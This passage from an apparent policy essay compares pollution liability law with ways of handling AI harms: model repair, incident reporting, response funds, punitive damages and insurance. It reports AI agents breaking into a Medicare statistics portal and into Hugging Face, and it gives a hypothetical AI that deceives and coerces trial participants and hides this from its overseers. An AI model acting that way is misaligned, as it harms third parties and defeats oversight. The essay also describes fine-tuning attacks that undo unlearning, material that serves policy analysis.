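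### Repairing a model that people are using

The simplest repair for a faulty hosted model is to restore an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, a few days after releasing an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The developer pays for this repair, although deployers may also have to pay to adjust their products.

If earlier versions have the same fault, the developer has to change the model and then decide when it is safe enough. A numerical goal is possible. If a model gives no dangerous answers in n independent tests, then with 95 per cent confidence:

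true failure rate < about 3 / n

The developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are dangerous, and about 3 million to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 are. The tests must also resemble what real users ask, which is harder than sampling water from a well.

A one-in-a-million risk means something different for a model than for a waste site. If each of the 5,000 people in a village has a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000,000 from a waste site, it is very unlikely that any of them will be harmed. A model that answers 100 million questions a day and fails at the same rate gives 100 dangerous answers every day. A cleanup goal for AI would have to account for how often people use the model and how bad each failure is.

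Some faults come from what the model has learned, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Researchers call attempts to remove such knowledge from a trained model *unlearning*, and so far these have worked poorly against people who want the knowledge back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used existing methods to try to remove a set of facts from a model, then retrained it on some of those facts. It regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the rest, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on just ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the dangerous abilities that one leading method was supposed to have removed.

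Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to work better than removing it later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of their models' training data. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models treated with other methods. But they could still use dangerous information if a user included it in the question, and they were small, with 6.9 billion weights each. Applying this method to a model already in service means training a replacement from scratch, which can be extremely expensive for frontier models.

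Unlearning is more like capping buried waste than digging it up. That may be good enough for a hosted model, because the developer controls how users can retrain it and can add filters. It is a poor repair for an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can undo the unlearning, and people who downloaded the original can keep using it.

### Reporting before the facts are complete

Most of these repairs work better if they start early, so pollution law requires companies to report quickly. Under the Superfund law, the person in charge of a site must report a release immediately if it exceeds a set quantity, which for PCE is 100 pounds. The report goes to the National Response Center, a federal office that passes it to the official who will handle the response. That official tells the state's governor. EPA rules prohibit a company from delaying its report because its information is incomplete.

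California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are the closest American equivalents for AI. Both apply to developers of frontier models.

| | Superfund law | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | A release above the listed quantity | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Largely the same kinds of incident |
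| Deadline | Immediately | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The National Response Center | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

The reporting deadlines differ a lot, but the definitions of a reportable incident matter more. A chemical company must report a spill based on its size, even if it has not hurt anyone yet. The state AI laws mostly require a report only when there is a death, an injury or a sign of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's malicious package probably would not qualify under either law, since it injured nobody and came nowhere near catastrophic damage. Neither law's reporting deadline covers telling the victim, who needs to know in order to change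 passwords.

Anthropic tried to contact all three affected organisations on 27 July, only three days after it identified the incidents, though it still had not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incidents had taken place in April, and the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

A slower case in Australia shows what a deadline could change. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

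OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. By then the portal had been open to the same attack for at least 88 days. OpenAI had apparently not noticed the break-in for the first 54 days, and for the next 29 it knew but had not told the agency. The agency took the portal offline five days after OpenAI emailed it.

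Under a 72-hour reporting deadline, OpenAI's email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But neither state law would probably have applied, because the break-in injured nobody. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in, since both start when the developer discovers the incident.

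OpenAI said it delayed because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The Superfund rules exclude this excuse. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI also said it would support mandatory reporting. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters, adds that Anthropic would also welcome such a duty, and that both companies acknowledged that reporting is currently at their discretion.

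One drawback of early warnings is that some will be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* notes that staff checked the Medicare inbox only once a day and that it attracts hoaxes. If developers had to report every suspicion, a small agency could easily miss the serious ones. The National Response Center reduces this problem for chemicals because it is staffed around the clock and exists only to receive reports and pass them on. An AI equivalent could check that a report came from a developer and then telephone the victim.

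In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it plans a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The government has not yet said how many days "rapidly" means. Companies that report on time are likely to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*. That seems sensible, since developers already have reasons not to look for harm. To shorten the 54 days as well, the law would have to require developers to review their agents' logs regularly, perhaps within a week of each test.

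### Ordering a developer to act

A company that refuses a Superfund cleanup order without good reason faces daily fines. If the public fund then pays for the work, the company may also owe punitive damages of up to three times the cost. It generally cannot challenge the order in court until it has complied or been sued. If it complies and later shows that it was not liable, it can ask the fund for reimbursement.

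A similar order could require a developer to suspend an agent, preserve its logs, warn everyone whose systems the agent entered, and pay for an outside investigator. The developer of a hosted model can do all of these things.

Suspending a model could also do harm. If 300 hospitals use it to sort urgent scans, switching it off overnight might injure more patients than the fault would. EPA can provide another water supply when a well is contaminated. Similarly, an AI order could require the developer to keep an older version running, or it could give hospitals time to bring in more staff. An official would need expert advice to choose between these options, and many of the experts work for developers.

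The Superfund power is also discretionary. EPA's rules do not require it to respond at any particular time or give anyone a right to demand a response. A legislature that copied this for AI would depend on the regulator having enough staff and being willing to confront a powerful company.

### What a response fund could buy

A village with poisoned wells can't wait for a lawsuit, so the EPA can pay for urgent cleanup and bill the polluters later. Taxes on chemicals and oil supply part of the money, so those industries as a whole help cover orphan shares, the costs owed by polluters that no longer exist or can't pay.

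An AI response fund would be most useful to victims who cannot repair the damage themselves. A large bank has its own security team, but a rural hospital may have two technicians and no recent backup. The fund could send specialists to restore the hospital's systems, hire temporary staff during the outage and notify patients whose records an attacker had copied. It could pay for image searches and removal requests. It could also repair a weakness in widely used free software before an agent exploited it elsewhere, which might be the best value because one repair can protect thousands of organisations.

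Suppose the fund deals with 200 incidents a year at an average cost of $500,000, or $100 million in total. If investigators can trace 60 per cent of that cost to developers that can pay, the fund recovers $60 million. A levy on all developers would have to cover the other $40 million. The levy matters most for open-weight models, because they will probably cause many of the incidents that nobody can trace.

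After the Medicare incident, OpenAI voluntarily offered something like this. It promised Australian government and industry bodies technical help and credits from its own cyber-defence programme, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. This may help, but the company decides how much to give and who receives it. An agency might also prefer a different supplier after an OpenAI agent has just entered its systems. An independent fund could give victims money and let them choose their own supplier.

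*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a broader fund, modelled on the schemes that protect bank deposits. It would compensate people when a court could not hold anyone liable because the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too slow or expensive. AI companies would have to join and pay in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. Because companies would pay in advance, money would be available at once and they wouldn't receive a large bill during a crisis.

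The proposal is strongest on funding. Charging developers by risk would reward the safer ones, though the regulator would need a decent measure of risk. The proposal would also require victims who accept an award to give up the right to sue. That is reasonable when the award is full compensation, but not when it only covers emergency repairs, since a hospital shouldn't have to choose between working computers and a later claim for lost income. Under Superfund, by comparison, villagers whose water is cleaned up with Superfund money can still sue over their illnesses.

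Erdélyi and Erdélyi think a shock large enough to empty the fund is very unlikely, which looks optimistic now that AI agents have broken into several real organisations. A limit like EPA's $2 million or twelve months, with exceptions for emergencies, could protect a response fund.

The fund would also face the disputes that Tran expects over what counts as an AI incident. A hospital that finds its files locked does not know whether the attacker used AI, and finding out might take months. The fund could pay for urgent repairs whenever AI was a plausible cause, and prove that AI was involved only when it tried to recover the money from a developer. It would then pay for some attacks that did not involve AI, and developers would object to funding those. Taxpayers could cover that part, since the hospital has to be running again whoever attacked it.

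## Losses too large to pay and harms that cannot be undone

A response fund with $100 million a year could get a few hundred hospitals running again, but it would hardly matter after a loss of $1 trillion. A lawsuit would not recover much of that sum either, because a court can take only what a company has. Harm from AI could defeat a liability rule in three ways:

- the loss exceeds the firm's assets and insurance;
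- money cannot undo the loss;
- nobody is left to sue, or no court is left to hear the case.

A loss too large to pay is not always a harm that cannot be undone, or the reverse. If a chatbot's advice kills one man, no payment brings him back, but a large developer can easily pay what a court would award. If an AI agent wipes the records of thousands of companies, $2 trillion might repair all the damage, but hardly any firm could pay that much.

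Pollution law regularly deals with losses that the responsible firms can't pay for, since bankrupt firms at a waste dump leave their share of the bill to others. Permanent losses are less common. The dusky seaside sparrow, a subspecies that lived only in marshes on Florida's Atlantic coast, died out partly because people sprayed DDT and flooded its habitat to control mosquitoes. The last one died in captivity in 1987. Public trustees cannot use Superfund's natural resource damages to bring back an extinct animal, but they might buy marshland for other birds. The statute excuses a firm from these damages if an official environmental study identified the permanent loss beforehand and a permit allowed it, so an agency has to decide whether the loss is acceptable before it happens.

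No pollution statute provides for a disaster that leaves no one to claim compensation. That possibility arises in arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a developer with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The gamble is therefore bad for the world even without counting future generations, but no court could make the developer pay if the world were destroyed.

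According to Weil (2024), courts undervalue even a single death because damages usually leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Weil considers changing this rule in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why limited assets weaken liability

A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. Shavell (1986) used this example in *The Judgment Proof Problem* to explain what happens when someone has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. In his other example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets can build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

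Shavell found that the problem is less serious under negligence than under strict liability. Let A be the firm's assets, which are smaller than the possible loss. Let p be the probability of an accident without a certain precaution and r the probability with it. A firm that considers only its average costs takes the precaution if

- under strict liability: cost of precaution < (p − r) × A
- under negligence: cost of precaution < p × A

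Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens, whereas under strict liability the firm only reduces its chance of having to pay.

Suppose a chemical company with $100 million in assets could cause a $1 billion accident. A $1.5 million valve would reduce the probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which is worth $10 million to society. Under strict liability, the valve reduces the company's expected payment from $2 million to $1 million, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the valve reduces the expected payment from $2 million to nothing, so the company buys it. But if the company had only $50 million, its expected payment without the valve would be $1 million, so it wouldn't spend $1.5 million on the valve under either rule. Shavell concluded more generally that firms with very low assets act negligently even under a negligence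 rule.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses the ranking of the two rules when precautions require spending rather than effort. Victims cannot claim money that a bankrupt firm has already spent on safety, so under strict liability they in effect pay for some of the precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect matters less when an accident is unlikely. If the probability of an accident is 1 per cent, each dollar of care costs the firm about 99 cents. This discount would not change the chemical company's decision and is unlikely to change many decisions about rare AI catastrophes.

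### One trillion dollars or five

Ramakrishnan applies the argument to a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a new model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in property damage.

Suppose the developer has $800 billion and the more dangerous release would earn it an extra $3 billion. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $8 billion either way, since either disaster would bankrupt it. It therefore chooses the more dangerous release, although this adds $40 billion of expected harm. Under negligence, a jury might hold the developer liable only for the more dangerous release. If the developer could be sure of that, it would choose the safer release, giving up $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $8 billion.

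The result depends on how well juries can tell the two releases apart. The developer gives up the $3 billion only if the safer release makes a jury at least 37.5 percentage points less likely to find it negligent. After a trillion-dollar disaster, jurors may doubt that anybody was careful. If they would blame the developer 85 per cent of the time after the safer release and 95 per cent of the time after the more dangerous one, the safer release saves it only $800 million on average. Ramakrishnan is right that even this is an incentive, and strict liability provides none, but in this example it is too small to outweigh the $3 billion.

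He also gives a more detailed example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
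| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures. Negligence would improve that choice if juries excused any firm that took the advanced measures, because the developer could then escape liability for only $50 million. But if juries demanded the comprehensive measures, which are best for society, escaping liability would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to take the basic measures and risk losing in court. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, even if juries made no mistakes, the comprehensive measures would be the cheapest choice only for a developer with more than $30 billion. He nevertheless writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive measures.

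He concedes that a negligence rule only reduces the problem, because lawsuits are expensive and courts make errors. He adds that a past disaster can make a developer more reckless. Suppose a firm with $50 billion is waiting for a trial that it has an 80 per cent chance of losing, and a loss would bankrupt it. The firm has only a 20 per cent chance of keeping its $50 billion, so it behaves as though a second disaster would cost it $10 billion. It may rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

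### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the accident and the risk it had taken.

In a hypothetical case, releasing a model carries a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.001 per cent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million per release. Since a court can collect this only in the 1 per cent of releases that lead to the smaller accident, it has to charge a hundred times as much:

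punitive damages = (probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) / probability of accident = $100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

Before the release, the developer therefore expects to pay 1 per cent of $10.1 billion, or $101 million. This equals the combined expected harm from the accident and the catastrophe. The developer would release the model only if it expected to earn more than that.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, and each participant receives an extra $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is enough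 only if such a system is almost certain to cause an accident that leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten such systems did, the punitive damages would have to be ten times higher. In the interview with Filan, Weil says that courts should spread the charge for catastrophic risk across the cases in which victims can sue.

Weil mainly wants to influence developers rather than compensate victims, which explains the odd-looking result that an injured person could receive 200 times their loss. His January 2024 paper discusses diverting some of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

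Weil would also set a higher award when the precautions that prevent the small accident would make the catastrophe less likely. If a developer could have prevented the clinical trial accident by training the system not to deceive people, the same training might prevent something much worse, so the award should be high. If correcting a dosage table would have been enough, the award should be low.

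The developer must also be able to pay the punitive damages. If the smaller accident had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening instead of 1 per cent, the damages would rise to $100 billion, which would bankrupt most developers. Weil's solution therefore works best when small accidents are much more common than catastrophes.

### A ratio of 100 to 1

Current law would block most awards of this size. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil does not expect courts to drop this requirement on their own. A state legislature could drop it, but the Supreme Court also limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process.

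In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million of compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. The hypothetical $10 billion award has a ratio of 100 to 1. With a limit of 9 to 1, the developer would pay $900 million, and its expected payment for the catastrophic risk would be $9 million per release instead of $100 million.

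Weil can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the company's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm it had allowed courts to count was harm to the plaintiff. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection to the clinical trial. This limit may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio, because it rules out the basis of Weil's calculation.

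Weil suggests that a statute announcing the rule in advance would help, since part of the Court's concern is that companies should know what penalties they face. It would not answer the objection about strangers. A legislature might do better to have the developer pay the charge to the state as a fee for the risk, although a court could still strike it down as an excessive fine. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would let a state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure was disrupted. But liability under the Act begins only after a catastrophe, so these penalties would probably not apply to near misses.

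### If there is no warning

Punitive damages also require a smaller accident with the same cause. Filan worries that the most capable AI systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replies that developers need only expect an accident that leads to a lawsuit, and that some dangerous systems would probably be detected early. A system might aim only to finish the clinical trial, whether or not someone caught it afterwards, or it might try to seize power and fail.

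The incidents of 2026 give his reply some support. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did limited damage, but the same behavior in a more capable system could have been disastrous. The case also shows how hard the proposal would be to apply. If the victim spent $2 million on repairs and a jury put the catastrophic risk at $2 billion, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1.

Weil accepts that some catastrophes may have no smaller version. His scheme would then give developers no reason to guard against them. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely, and the absence of accidents would then be a misleading sign of safety.

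Even after a clear near miss, people would disagree about how likely a catastrophe had been. If the chance in the earlier example were 0.0001 per cent, the punitive damages would be $1 billion, and if it were 0.01 per cent they would be $100 billion. A jury has no reliable way to choose between these figures. Weil expects each side's expert witnesses to argue about them, and thinks juries' errors will not matter much as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

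Unbiased errors in jury awards leave a developer's average payment correct only if the developer can pay every award. Suppose juries award $1 billion half the time and $19 billion half the time, which averages the correct $10 billion. A developer with $12 billion is judgment-proof above that amount, so it pays $1 billion in the first case and $12 billion in the second, an average of $6.5 billion.

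The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that would raise punitive damages with each item a case met on a list of danger signs. Weil objects that many of these signs are matters of degree and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. He also argues that any policy to reduce AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least gets to see how one system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's figure more reliable.

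### Money set aside in advance

Financial assurance is insurance, a bond or set-aside money that a firm must show before it acts, to cover later harm. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a 1976 statute separate from Superfund, requires it for operating hazardous-waste sites. The owner must estimate in writing the cost of hiring an outside contractor to close the site at the most expensive point in its working life, and update the figure each year for inflation. To show that the money will be available, the owner can use a trust fund, a bond, a letter of credit, insurance or, if it is financially strong enough, its own accounts.

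Suppose a site can hold 10,000 drums and a contractor charges $500 to remove each one. Removing them all would cost $5 million, capping the ground $2 million, and monitoring $1 million, so the owner must show that $8 million will be available. Regulators can check this total because they know how many drums the site can hold and what contractors charge.

Under the same rules, regulators estimate harm where they can, but for injuries to neighbours they require standard round amounts of cover rather than an estimate for each site. The minimum is $1 million per sudden accident and, at landfills and similar sites, $3 million per gradual leak.

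An AI regulator could similarly estimate the cost of investigating an incident, warning the victims and restoring their computers. For injuries and damage, it could require more cover for more dangerous models, as Weil suggests. For example, if tests showed that a model could disable hospital networks without human help, and the worst plausible attack would affect 200 hospitals at $15 million each, the developer would need $3 billion of cover. Unlike the number of drums, the figure of 200 is a guess about attackers and defences, and each new model could make it out of date.

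Weil would then let the market decide whether the model is released, since the developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or its investors to put up enough capital. He would also require insurance for training, which matters because harm can occur before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Allowing AI developers to rely on their own finances instead of insurance, as some waste companies do, would be risky because a developer's value could collapse after the disaster it was supposed to pay for.

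Shavell's 2005 article explains when compulsory insurance makes people more careful. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay only $1,000 without insurance. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can observe how careful they are, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves them $500 in premiums, instead of the $100 in expected payments it would save them without insurance.

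If the insurer cannot observe how careful a customer is, insurance reduces the incentive to take care, because the customer is protected from lawsuits and pays the same premium however careless they are. It may then be better to require a minimum level of assets instead. Shavell adds that either requirement can exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best amount to require is often less than the whole possible loss. For example, a university laboratory would be excluded if a regulator demanded billions of dollars of cover for a useful model with a very small risk.

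Insurers might be able to observe some of the care that AI developers take, such as whether they keep logs or isolate their test machines, but it is less clear that they could tell whether a model had learned to hide its intentions. Trout expects them to model how a disaster could happen, as nuclear insurers do, because there are too few past claims to calculate the risk. Peer pressure may help too. He describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own safety body. The institute shared the warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

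### What insurers will cover

Insurers' treatment of AI in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a large compulsory policy would be hard to buy. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, produced optional clauses, available from January 2026, that let insurers exclude claims about generative AI from general business policies. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader clause, for some of its professional and management policies, that excludes almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

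Insurers are especially worried about many claims arriving at once. A brake failure at one lorry company usually doesn't affect others, but a fault in an AI model used by thousands of businesses could affect all of them on the same day. An insurer can't spread that risk by signing up more customers.

Some insurers, by contrast, have begun to cover AI losses. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, for losses caused by chatbots and other AI tools that perform badly. That July a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering a combination of safety standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. These products could encourage buyers to be more careful, because the insurer checks the AI system before covering it. But they are intended for ordinary business losses, not for losses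 on the scale of a disabled power grid.

Developers seem to have little insurance compared with the harm they could cause. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's insurance for AI risks at up to $300 million, although sources disagreed about the figure. In 2024 Weil told Filan that he understood the largest policies to be worth about $10 billion, which would pay for 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life. He would let developers prove that they could insure more, and use punitive damages for any risk above the limit.

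The ARCH Act's findings describe harms that no victim, deployer or "downstream provider can absorb or insure against", but the Act does nothing to make sure that the developer can. It requires no insurance, bond or minimum level of assets.

### Payment afterwards or permission beforehand

Weil wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance, with other policies filling the gaps. Ramakrishnan thinks liability cannot be the main tool, because the worst harms would bankrupt the developer and the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating such harms.

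Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations that help in choosing between the two approaches:

- whether private firms or regulators know more about the risk;
- whether the firm could pay for the harm;
- whether anyone would sue;
- how much each system costs to run.

Frontier AI developers understand their models better than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on liability. The case for regulation is that a developer might be unable to pay for the harm or might never be sued, and this matters more as the possible disaster gets bigger. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using them together is generally an advantage.

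Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, Weil expects detailed safety rules to require some measures that achieve little and to omit others that would help. A company that had followed the rules would have no reason to look for better measures. He also thinks Congress is unlikely to write rules that reliably protect people.

This argument is less effective against the independent checks that Ramakrishnan wants before anyone is harmed. An inspector who doesn't know how to make every model safe can still notice that a developer skipped a test or ignored an alarming result. It would be harder to find experts who are independent of the developers.

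The two men are closer than their conclusions suggest. Weil accepts that liability works badly if there are no warning accidents, if developers move to countries with weaker laws or if governments take over AI development. He thinks the government may need to impose security rules on frontier developers and help them resist hackers working for foreign states. He also thinks open release may need direct regulation. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model does serious harm. Nobody could plausibly make Meta pay for that harm. Weil describes his insurance requirement as "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, since a developer without insurance could not release its model.

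They could still disagree about what happens to a developer that follows the rules and causes a disaster anyway. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the threat of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful innovation. They suggest that complying with safety standards should sometimes shield a firm from all liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Weil wants any new AI regulation to state expressly that it preserves the right to sue. His position seems safer for now, because full protection makes sense only if regulators know which precautions are enough. If experience showed that certain precautions worked, a reduced penalty for developers that took them would be easier to defend.

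Neither approach can help much if everyone makes the same mistake. Weil says that if a developer released a system that all the available evidence suggested was safe, no policy short of a ban would prevent the disaster, and he thinks a ban would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide. More likely, some of the evidence will point to danger and the developer will be too optimistic about it. The prospect of a lawsuit does little to correct a developer that sincerely expects no accident, but an independent inspector with the same test results might disagree before the release.
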